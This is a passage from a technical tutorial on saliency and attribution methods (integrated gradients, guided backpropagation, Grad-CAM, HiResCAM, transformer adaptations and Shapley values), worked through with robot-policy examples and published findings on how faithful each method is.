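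Saliency and guided backpropagation (described below) produced identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input produced different maps because the pixel values it multiplies by had changed. The integrated gradients maps differed when the baseline was all zeros, which is black in the first encoding and white in the second. They matched when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in each encoding.

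The same happens with the grasp score if the software subtracts 1 from both inputs and the function adds it back. The image (1, 0.5) becomes (0, −0.5), and a baseline of zeros now means a handle and a shadow at full strength. With this baseline, integrated gradients give (0, 0). With the baseline (−1, −1), which again means "neither present", they give (2/3, 1/3) as before.

Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a picture instead of a constant. They calculated a shift that would make a cat appear in the gradient times input map, and kept it small enough that the digit remained visible. The second network still recognized the digit, but the map showed a cat. The cat also appeared in integrated gradients with a black or zero baseline.

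This problem can be corrected in integrated gradients. The formula uses the difference between image and baseline, so applying the same shift to the baseline restores the original map, even with the cat. The experiment is a strong argument against defining a baseline as a number, such as "all zeros", without checking what picture it represents. For example, image preprocessing often subtracts a mean colour, so zero represents that colour. It is safer to choose a picture as the baseline and preprocess it in the same way as the camera frame.

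### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which produces much cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation passes the signal on if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also requires the backward signal to be positive. If a ReLU's input was 2 and the backward signal reaching it is −0.3, ordinary backpropagation passes on −0.3 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. According to the paper, the result is not a true gradient.

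In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found that the clean pictures from guided backpropagation have little to do with the classifier's decision. For a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation through the VGG-16 classifier gave almost the same picture for every class they tested, while the ordinary saliency map changed greatly from class to class. They also proved that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image.

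A filter that responds to an image patch slightly resembles that patch, even if its weights are random. Guided backpropagation adds up such filters using only positive weights, so the resemblances accumulate and reconstruct the image. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative weights cancel and leave noise. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand are enough for a good reconstruction.

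A sharp outline of the mug in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the policy used the mug. The method also leaves out everything that lowers the score. It passes the input-shift test but largely fails the randomization tests described in a later section, so passing the input-shift test is not enough to show that a method is reliable. This method is also awkward to apply to vision transformers, which mostly use smoother activation functions than the ReLU.

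### Do equal policies have equal gradients?

Ordinary gradients depend only on the function that a network computes. For a classifier, however, people usually care about the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, trace the freedom to alter logit gradients, mentioned earlier, to the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

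Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. However, it also adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient, which changes logit-based saliency maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* altered a classifier in this way, and the resulting logit-based maps highlighted the upper left corner of the image for different classes.

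Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients usually look sensible because ordinary training also turns the logits into a rough model of what images of each class look like, and the gradients reflect this model. They tested this on a ResNet-18 image classifier by adding training terms that strengthen or weaken the implicit model. Strengthening it made the gradients better at identifying pixels that could be removed without harming accuracy, and weakening it made them worse. The improvement came with a drop in classification accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%, or to 76.6% with a simpler penalty on the size of the gradients. They advise avoiding logit gradients, or using them only with models trained in one of these two ways.

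That may be too strict for ordinary models. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explaining logits instead of probabilities improved localization for both gradient-based and integration-based methods.

The argument applies unchanged to policies that choose discrete action tokens, but it does not carry over in its exact form to policies that output continuous actions. Continuous outputs go to the robot's controller without a softmax, so adding g to each of them changes the motion and therefore the policy.

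The same freedom exists wherever software discards part of the output. Some policies output a rotation as four or six raw numbers, which the software rescales to a valid rotation. Multiplying all the raw numbers by a positive function of the image leaves the rotation unchanged but alters their gradients. Computing the target score after the rescaling solves this problem. Clipping is harder to handle because, above a speed limit, the raw output can vary without affecting the robot, while the clipped output has a gradient of zero.

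Srinivas and Fleuret also give an approximate version of the argument that does not need a softmax. They add a ripple ε sin(mx) to the training loss. The loss changes by at most ε, but each derivative can change by up to mε, which is large if m is large. The same applies to a robot's actions. Suppose the two-pixel score s is a robot's forward speed in metres per second. Removing the ripple changes the speed by at most 0.02, but the derivative for v drops from 2 to 0. Two policies that drive almost identically can therefore have very different saliency maps. This does not prove that training produces such pairs, but the fluctuating derivatives of image classifiers suggest that it could.

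Integrated gradients are much less affected by this. In the example, if the sum has enough steps to follow the ripple, the attribution to v is 0.02[sin(100v) − sin(100v′)], which is never larger than 0.04.

### What the fixes cost

| Method | Forward and backward passes per map |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, gradient times input, guided backpropagation | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | n, often 20 to 50 |
| Integrated gradients | m, usually 20 to 300 |
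| Integrated gradients with r baselines | r × m |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | n × m (2,500 if both are 50) |

The passes for one map are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once. For a policy that refines an action over ten denoising steps, each pass may run the action head ten times. The starting noise should be the same in every pass. Otherwise the map mixes the effects of the image and the noise, and the completeness check no longer works.

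Wang and colleagues review many variants of integrated gradients. Expected gradients draw a new random baseline and a random point on the path for each sample, so k samples need only k passes while covering many baselines. Blur integrated gradients follow a path from a heavily blurred image to the sharp one, which removes the need to choose a baseline colour. Split integrated gradients stop once most of the rise in the score has occurred, because gradients on the plateau add noise to the map without explaining much of the score. Guided integrated gradients build the path adaptively by moving the pixels with the smallest derivatives, for example the lowest tenth, to their final values at each step. Wang and colleagues conclude that visible noise remains despite these improvements.

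Another option is to smooth the network itself. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLUs with Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and found that the explanations predicted the effect of small input changes more accurately. This requires no extra passes, but the map explains a slightly different network. For a robot policy, one would at least have to check that the smoothed copy outputs nearly the same actions.

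Because integrated gradients add up, an engineer can also sum them over a region such as the handle or the shadow, which averages out much of the speckle. LIME, a method that needs no gradients, divides the image into regions, switches random sets of them off, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that, for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's score for each region is close to the sum of integrated gradients over that region. With its default settings, LIME takes 1,000 forward passes, which may be acceptable when a policy runs on a remote server that returns actions but no gradients.

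## Grad-CAM on convolutional networks and transformers

Adding up pixel scores over a region makes a noisy map easier to read. Grad-CAM instead avoids most of the noise by stopping the backward pass at a late layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns, and scoring the cells of that layer's grid. Computing one map takes a forward pass and part of a backward pass.

### The algorithm

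Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of channel k in cell (i, j) of the chosen layer, Z the number of cells in the grid, and s the target score.

1. Run the model on the camera frame and keep the feature maps Aₖ.
2. Backpropagate from s to the chosen layer. This gives a gradient Gₖ(i, j) = ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every cell of every channel.
3. Average the gradients of each channel into one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Gₖ(i, j).
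4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative results to zero with a ReLU: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, rescale it to the range from 0 to 1, and lay it over the frame.

Each step of Grad-CAM discards information. Because the backward pass stops at one layer, the map does not show how the pixels produced the activations, so a bright cell over the mug could be due to its colour or its outline. Averaging the gradients hides where in the image a pattern raised the score and where it lowered it. Adding up the channels merges all patterns into one number per cell. Rescaling removes the absolute size of the scores.

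The ReLU removes evidence against the target. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that, in a classifier, negative cells probably belong to other classes. When they left the ReLU out, the error in locating objects on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Their argument doesn't apply to a turning rate, where a negative cell is evidence for turning the other way. They also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions that count against the target. An engineer can compute both maps, or skip the ReLU and draw the signed sum in two colours.

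### Why the map is coarse

Many common convolutional networks, such as the ResNet family, halve the width and height of their grid five times, which reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM then has 49 values for 50,176 pixels, so each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If a mug's handle is 20 pixels wide, one cell may hold the handle, part of the mug's body and some of the table. The smooth edges in the finished heatmap come from interpolating between these values.

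Even VGG's finer grid of 14 by 14 cells has this problem. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a segmentation network and found that it missed bicycles, possibly because their thin frames are hard to capture at that resolution. Cables, tool handles and the rims of glasses might cause similar trouble for a robot.

An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its channels respond to simpler patterns. In tests on two classifiers, Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers located a tiger cat progressively less well. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers but changed more where the network reduced the size of its grid. If maps from two models come from different layers, the choice of layer may therefore explain some of the difference between them.

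To add fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that largely reproduces the edges in the photograph. They call the result Guided Grad-CAM. It fails the randomization tests described in a later section, which plain Grad-CAM passes.

To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the change in the classifier's score with the intensity of the map. The rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

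### When the average misleads

Suppose a layer has a single feature map, with these activations and gradients:

A = [[2, 0], [0, 2]]

G = [[5, −1], [−1, −2]]

The channel responds to handles and has found two, one at the top left and one at the bottom right. The target score is the motion towards the mug on the left. The average gradient is (5 − 1 − 1 − 2)/4 = 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives

L = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]].

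Grad-CAM shows both handles as equally strong evidence in favour, but the gradients differ between the two cells. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 10 at the top left and −4 at the bottom right, so the second handle lowers the score.

The two empty cells also affect the result. If their gradients were −2 instead of −1, the average would be −0.25 and the ReLU would set the whole map to zero, even though the products at the two handles would still be 10 and −4.

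A pattern often affects a classifier's output in much the same way wherever it appears, but its effect on a robot's movements depends on its position. For example, a policy that steers away from obstacles might have a channel that responds to them. If left turns are positive, an obstacle on the left lowers the turning rate and one on the right raises it. If the gradients are −1 throughout the left half of the grid and +1 throughout the right half, they average to zero, and the channel vanishes from the map even if an obstacle on the right made the robot turn left. The same averaging made Grad-CAM highlight every person in the picture when Zhao and Chan used it to explain a single detection.

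### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the average. Their method multiplies every activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Gₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j).

This is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels. In the example it gives 10 and −4, and a ReLU then sets the −4 to zero, so only the first handle remains.

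For some networks, Draelos and Carin can prove that the result is exact. If one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the score is a weighted sum of all activations plus a constant b:

s = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) + b.

The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, so H(i, j) is exactly what cell (i, j) adds to the score, and the values of H sum to s − b. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights in a channel with their average, a value the network never uses.

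ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet classifiers average each feature map before the final layer. Every cell of a channel then has the same weight, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging, and it produces the same map as HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer. Class activation mapping, Grad-CAM's predecessor, was designed for this structure. A robot policy that contains a ResNet may pass the feature maps through several more layers before it outputs an action. The two maps can then differ, and neither method comes with a guarantee. Draelos and Carin state that they know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for arbitrary networks.

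HiResCAM also has the same saturation problem as gradient times input. Once the grasp score reaches its ceiling, both HiResCAM and Grad-CAM return a blank map.

Draelos and Carin tested how much the average matters in practice by training variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that skip the final averaging. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 object classes. The researchers then showed 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps to 42 online workers, who did not know which method had produced which map. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn object outlines in both networks.

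The less accurate explanation therefore looked better. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to measure whether an explanation is correct, because a classifier may really be using the rails to recognize a train. The error was more worrying in chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. For a robot, the opposite error may be more harmful. If a policy relies on a small mark next to the mug, a map that spreads over the whole mug will falsely reassure the engineer.

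### A network that cannot use part of the image

Normally nobody knows for certain which pixels a network ignores. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier for which they did know this. They removed the last pooling step from VGG16, so that its convolutional part passes a 14 by 14 grid to a fully connected layer. They then fixed at zero all weights between the grid's lower nine rows and that layer, and trained the network on ImageNet.

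The cells in the upper five rows draw on pixels well below their own squares, so part of the lower image still affects the output. Tracing the connections back shows that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect it. The classifier put the right class among its top five in 87.0% of cases, against 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights. It probably still worked reasonably well because the main object in an ImageNet photograph tends to be near the centre.

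Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. For the first set, they spliced together pairs of ImageNet photographs. For the second, they asked an image generator for photographs of one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results to fit. They then took the square root of the sum of the map's squared values in the unseen strip and expressed it as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. Any score above 0 is an error, and a map that was equally bright everywhere would score 49.

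Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on the spliced images and 21.6 on the generated ones. It therefore favoured the visible part but also highlighted animals that could not have influenced the prediction. Of the eight methods in the study, only HiResCAM scored 0.

This happens because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. If a channel responds to fur, and fur in the upper part of the image raises the score, the channel gets a positive weight. Grad-CAM then applies this weight to fur everywhere, including in cells with no connection to the output.

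Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this for a small network with one convolutional layer, one pooling step and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half are zero, and all other weights are random. With more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM score of a cell is positive whenever its patch of the image is not completely black, even in the lower half. In this untrained network, a cell's weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, but the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem therefore shows that the Grad-CAM formula does not itself suppress unseen cells, while the evidence that the problem remains after training comes from the trained VGG network.

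HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its map was blank over too much of the image. The map was zero in the lower nine rows of the grid, which cover 61% of the image once enlarged, but only 24% of the image had no influence. The other 37% could affect the prediction through the cells above. HiResCAM is provably exact about which cells this kind of network uses if one fully connected layer follows, but drawing a cell as a square on the photograph understates the area its activation depends on. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network has several fully connected layers, so the proof does not cover it. The map was zero in the strip simply because of the missing connections.

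Few networks have large blocks of weights that are exactly zero, so the experiment shows that the error can occur, but not how large it usually is. The error matters to engineers because a highlight on a shadow or a wall may be there only because the same pattern appears elsewhere in the frame.

### Other ways to weight the feature maps

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on this family of methods. The methods typically compute a weighted sum of feature maps, and most of the papers differ in how they compute the weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the resulting map.

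**Grad-CAM++** (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) changes how Grad-CAM averages gradients, because a plain average favours patterns that cover a large area. In the paper's example, three feature maps with 80 cells each respond to parts of the scene that cover 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part almost disappears. This matters when a picture contains several objects of the same class that excite different channels.

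Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and gives each remaining one a coefficient before adding them up. The coefficients come from second and third derivatives, but the method applies an exponential function to the score, which makes these derivatives easy to compute. For a network with ReLUs, the coefficient of a cell with gradient G reduces to

1 / (2 + G · S),

where S is the sum of the channel's activations. In the example with two handles, S is 4 and the only positive gradient is 5. The channel's weight is therefore 5/22, or about 0.23, apart from a factor that rescaling removes. Both handles again light up equally. Grad-CAM++ still has one weight per channel, and since it ignores negative gradients, it has even less chance of noticing that the second handle lowers the score.

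**Score-CAM** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients and instead weights each channel by the score the model produces in an extra forward pass. The method enlarges the channel's feature map to image size, rescales it to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the areas where the channel is active stay bright. A softmax over the scores gives the weights. A layer with 512 channels needs 512 extra passes. Darkening the rest of the photograph amounts to using a black baseline, which brings the same difficulties. The softmax makes every weight positive, so no channel can count as evidence against the target.

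Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the relative drop in the score as that map's weight. LayerCAM keeps the positive gradient of each cell, which makes finer maps from earlier layers more useful. Finer-CAM changes the target score instead of the weights to explain why one class scores higher than a similar one. Shap-CAM sets the weights with Shapley values, as described in the next section.

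The table compares the eight methods that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested. Lower values are better.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Unseen strip, spliced images | Unseen strip, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of the channel | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, each with its own coefficient | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active cells more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
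| Score-CAM | Score when only the channel's active area stays bright | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when the channel is zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights optimized to keep the score of the masked image high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, without any target score | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, but this barely helps because they still apply one weight to each whole feature map. Eigen-CAM performs slightly worse than a uniformly bright map.

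### Transformers have no feature map

Most current robot policies process camera images with a vision transformer, an architecture that Grad-CAM's formula does not cover. A standard example is ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 12 layers. It represents an image as 196 patch tokens and adds a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches. Each token is a list of 768 numbers. The network computes the class scores from only the final layer's class token.

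Treating each of the 768 positions in the list as a channel gives the closest equivalent to a feature map. The software removes the class token, arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, and continues as for a convolutional network. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) systematically sets out the decisions that have to be made first.

The first decision is the layer, because attention mixes the tokens more thoroughly from one layer to the next.

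Each layer also has several tensors, or arrays of numbers, to choose from. A layer normalizes the tokens, exchanges information among them by attention, and adds the result to the tokens that came in. It then normalizes again, passes each token separately through a small network, and adds that result as well. Wall and colleagues list six tensors: the tokens after the first normalization, the attention weights, the output of each attention head, the tokens after the second normalization, the output of the small network, and the tokens that leave the layer. A widely used library, pytorch-grad-cam, uses the first of these, which includes information mixed in by earlier layers but not by the current layer's attention.

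It also matters whose gradients set the channel weights. One option is to average over the patch tokens, as Grad-CAM averages over cells:

αₖ = (1/196) Σᵢ ∂s/∂Fᵢₖ,

where Fᵢₖ is the k-th number of patch token i. The other is to use the gradient of the class token alone, ∂s/∂F_class,ₖ, and apply it to the patch tokens. In either case, the score of patch i is max(0, Σₖ αₖ Fᵢₖ). Both options use one weight per channel for the whole image, so the averaging failure can occur here too, or something very like it.

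When tensors are separate for each attention head, the user also has to choose whether to add the heads before or after applying the ReLU. Suppose that for one patch the weighted sum is 3 in one head and −4 in another. Adding the heads first gives −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the patch is dark. Applying the ReLU to each head first gives 3 and 0, which add to 3, so the patch is bright.

With 12 layers, six tensors and two sources of gradients, ViT-B/16 has 144 possible maps for one image and one target score, not counting the different ways to combine heads. Wall and colleagues put the number at "well over 100". They computed such maps for a photograph of a terrier that the model classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the negative of a map of the dog. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last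 layer. A single photograph cannot show which map is the most faithful, and Wall and colleagues do not claim that it does. But the differences between the maps show that reporting only "we used Grad-CAM" does not tell readers which map was computed.

### Why the last layer can be blank

The usual advice for convolutional networks is to apply Grad-CAM to the last layer that still has a spatial grid. Doing the same in a vision transformer can produce a nearly empty map, because patch tokens influence the class scores only by passing information to the class token through attention. After the last layer's attention step, changing a patch token no longer affects the output, so its gradient is zero, and so is any channel weight averaged over patch tokens. Rescaling the map may then turn rounding errors into a visible pattern.

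Using the class token's gradient at the same point fills the map again, but the formula then applies weights from that gradient to patch tokens that cannot affect the score. The map may still resemble the object because the patch tokens contain information about it. But as with the unseen strip in the VGG experiment, it highlights something the rest of the network does not use. Using a tensor from before the last attention step avoids this problem.

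Some transformer classifiers avoid this bottleneck by averaging the patch tokens at the end, which gives each token a path to the output. In a VLA model, the image encoder often passes all its patch tokens to the language model, so the map from the encoder's last layer need not be blank. The same problem can occur later in the model if the part that produces the actions reads only certain action tokens from the language model's last layer. The image tokens in that layer then have zero gradients after the final attention step. Before interpreting a map, an engineer should check that the chosen tensor has a path to the action.

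Vision transformers also use some patch tokens to store information about the whole image, and these tokens often dominate attribution scores, according to earlier work by Darcet and colleagues cited in *FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026). A bright square on a bare wall could therefore mean that the network stores such information in that patch's token, not that the wall's appearance affects the robot. Changing the wall and running the policy again would help to distinguish the two.

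### Gradients of attention weights

Many adaptations of Grad-CAM to transformers, including the GRAF-VLA method described at the start, use the attention weights instead of the token vectors. A typical version keeps the positive products of attention weights and their gradients, as GRAF-VLA does, and averages them over the heads. Because these methods multiply each weight by its own gradient, they resemble HiResCAM more than Grad-CAM, although papers often call them Grad-CAM.

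FocusViT adds two refinements. It gives more influence to heads with larger gradients. If ∇Aₕ contains the gradients for head h, the weight of that head is

wₕ = Σ|∇Aₕ| / Σ over all heads of Σ|∇A|.

FocusViT also leaves out the early layers, whose attention tends to be noisy, and adds up the maps from the remaining layers. The cut-off is the layer that gives the best faithfulness score on validation images. On five image collections, the correlation between the map and the model's behaviour ranged from 0.034 to 0.156 for FocusViT and from 0 to 0.029 for Grad-CAM. FocusViT did better on each collection, but all the correlations are low.

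Ali and colleagues describe the gradient as that of the class logits in one passage, but their formula uses the gradient of the loss. A patch that supports the correct class raises that class's logit and lowers the loss, so the two gradients have opposite signs. The ReLU would keep the supporting patches with the logit gradient and the opposing patches with the loss gradient. Anyone who reimplements the method first needs to determine which gradient is intended.

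Models that combine images with text add another choice. In a common design called cross-attention, each word draws on the image tokens. The attention weights form a table with a row for each word and a column for each image patch, so each word has its own map. The cross-attention outputs correspond to words and have no spatial arrangement, so they can't be turned into a map of the scene. Wall and colleagues computed maps for the caption "A dog on a white bed" with BLIP, a model that judges whether a text matches an image. The maps varied by word and layer, and in later layers they became diffuse or vanished for ordinary words.

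If a robot is told to pick up the white mug, the maps for "white" and "mug" may differ, and averaging over all the words gives "the" and "up" as much weight as "mug". Many VLA models instead put image, text and action tokens into one sequence, so the user has to choose which rows of the attention table to use. The rows of the action tokens are the natural starting point for explaining a movement.

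### The audit of 175 papers

In an August 2026 audit, Wall and colleagues examined how researchers handle these choices. They searched for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept those from the main computer vision conferences, the machine learning conference NeurIPS and the journal *IEEE Access*. Of about 550 candidates, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. Wall and colleagues read all 175 and recorded what each cited as the basis of its method.

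| Basis given for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification, or earlier work that the paper clearly followed | 26 |
| Earlier work on transformers, without stating that the paper used its method | 18 |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 |
| No source at all | 13 |

So only 26 papers (15%) justified their adaptation or traced it to a source. Thirteen of them each presented a different method, and the other 13 adopted one of those methods. The most popular method, from the vision-language model ALBEF, was adopted by eight papers. Nine of the 13 methods were not adopted by any other paper in the collection.

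Most of the papers (135) used the maps only as illustrations. Another 23 used them as part of a larger system, for instance to propose the outline of an object, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis. An unclear definition matters more in the last two groups because it affects results as well as figures.

The audit measures only what papers report, so a map with no stated basis may still have been computed sensibly, and a map with a citation may still be unfaithful. The collection leaves out the main robotics conferences, so the percentages may not hold for papers on robot policies, whose Grad-CAM figures a later section examines. Still, robotics papers use the same software on the same kinds of image encoder, so there is little reason to expect their descriptions to be more complete.

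The number of possible maps also makes it easy to mislead oneself. If an engineer tries several layers and keeps the map that best covers the mug, that map would look convincing even if the policy depended mostly on the table. Wall and colleagues warn that researchers may make such a choice unintentionally and that readers cannot detect it if the paper does not describe the procedure.

### What to report for a transformer map

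Wall and colleagues do not recommend one correct version. They ask authors to specify the version they used. Together with the target score, someone who wants to reproduce the map of a robot policy needs to know:

- the exact model, and whether the layer belongs to the image encoder, the language model or the action head
- the number of the layer, and the tensor within it, including whether it comes before or after normalization and attention
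- which tokens' gradients set the weights: patch, class, word or action tokens
- for attention weights, which tokens draw on which, and whether the map covers one word or an average over several
- which dimensions the software averages or adds up, how it combines heads and layers, and whether the ReLU comes before or after
- what happens to tokens that do not represent a patch, and how the others return to their places in each camera image
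- the size of the grid, the method of enlargement and the rescaling

Giving the software's name and version helps but does not replace this list, because the user of a library usually chooses the layer. A paper should also explain how the layer was chosen. It is best to choose it using separate images, before looking at the failure in question, and to show the maps from a few neighbouring layers as well. If the highlight moves from the mug to the table from one layer to the next, neither map alone is good evidence of what the robot relied on.

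## Shapley values and SHAP for images

Shapley values measure the effect of removing whole regions of an image. Computing them requires only the model's outputs on altered copies of the image, whereas gradient saliency and Grad-CAM require the model's gradients. But Shapley values take many model evaluations, and the result depends strongly on how the image is divided into regions and what replaces a missing region.

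### Image regions as players

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint effort. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. If the profit is known for every possible group of employees, the Shapley value determines how much each employee should receive.

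For an image, the players are n regions, and a coalition S is any subset of them. Let v(S) be the target score when the model receives an image that shows only the regions in S, with the baseline everywhere else. Then v(N), where N is the set of all regions, is the score on the real frame, and v(∅) is the score on the baseline alone. The Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

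where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of region i, the change in the score when i joins S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

In the grasp example, v is 0 with neither region, 1 with the handle alone, 0.5 with the shadow alone and 1 with both. There are only two orders:

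| Order | Handle adds | Shadow adds |
|---|---|---|
| Handle, then shadow | 1 | 0 |
| Shadow, then handle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The handle receives a Shapley value of 0.75 and the shadow 0.25. Integrated gradients gave 2/3 and 1/3 because that method increases both inputs together along a straight path, whereas the Shapley calculation switches each region fully on in turn.

The model produces its complete output for each altered image, so one set of evaluations is enough to explain every component of an action chunk. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each target score. If the policy starts from random noise, every evaluation must use the same noise, as with integrated gradients.

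### What makes the Shapley value unique

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that has all of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two regions that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a region that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Additivity:** the values for the sum of two target scores are the sums of the separate values.

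Lundberg and Lee reach the same result through a property called consistency. It requires that if a model changes so that a region's marginal contributions all stay the same or increase, the region's value must not decrease.

These properties guarantee less than they may seem to. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that uniqueness depends on additivity, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the dummy property. The properties also concern the game v, not the model. As Chen and colleagues note, they hold for every definition of v(S), even though different definitions can give very different maps for the same model.

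### Fewer players, fewer coalitions

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating v for all 2ⁿ coalitions. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) estimates that this would take tens of trillions of years for an image of only 10 by 10 pixels, even at one nanosecond per evaluation. A fast exact method for the general case is unlikely, because the problem is NP-hard, according to the survey of the field in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

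**Grouping pixels** reduces the number of players. The groups can be grid squares, object outlines, or superpixels, which are patches of adjacent pixels with similar colour. Twelve regions give 4,096 coalitions, and querying a policy once for each takes about three and a half minutes at 50 milliseconds per query. Twenty regions give about a million coalitions, which would take more than 14 hours.

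**Permutation sampling** estimates the average from a random selection of orders:

1. Draw a random order of the regions.
2. Start from the baseline image and add the regions one at a time in that order.
3. Record how much the score changes with each addition.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each region's changes.

With 20 regions and 100 orders, this takes about 1,900 evaluations, or a minute and a half at the same speed. Within each order the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates do too. In the grasp example the handle adds 1 or 0.5, so after 100 orders the standard error of its estimate is 0.025. Antithetic sampling, a common refinement, follows each order with its reverse, which gives the exact answer for two regions.

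**KernelSHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It approximates v with an additive function,

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the regions i in S,

and chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared difference between g(S) and v(S), with the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces g to match v exactly on both. With ten regions, a coalition of one or nine regions has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, the software samples coalitions according to their weights.

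For the grasp score, the constraints are φ₀ = 0 and φ_handle + φ_shadow = 1. The two remaining coalitions have equal weight, so the regression minimizes (1 − φ_handle)² + (0.5 − φ_shadow)². The solution is again φ_handle = 0.75 and φ_shadow = 0.25. LIME fits the same kind of linear model, but it uses heuristic weights and generally does not produce Shapley values.

Chen and colleagues compared such estimators on three tabular datasets. KernelSHAP with antithetic sampling converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that draw more samples for the features whose contributions vary most did better. Many regions of a camera frame probably have almost no effect on the action, so this adaptive sampling may help with fine grids.

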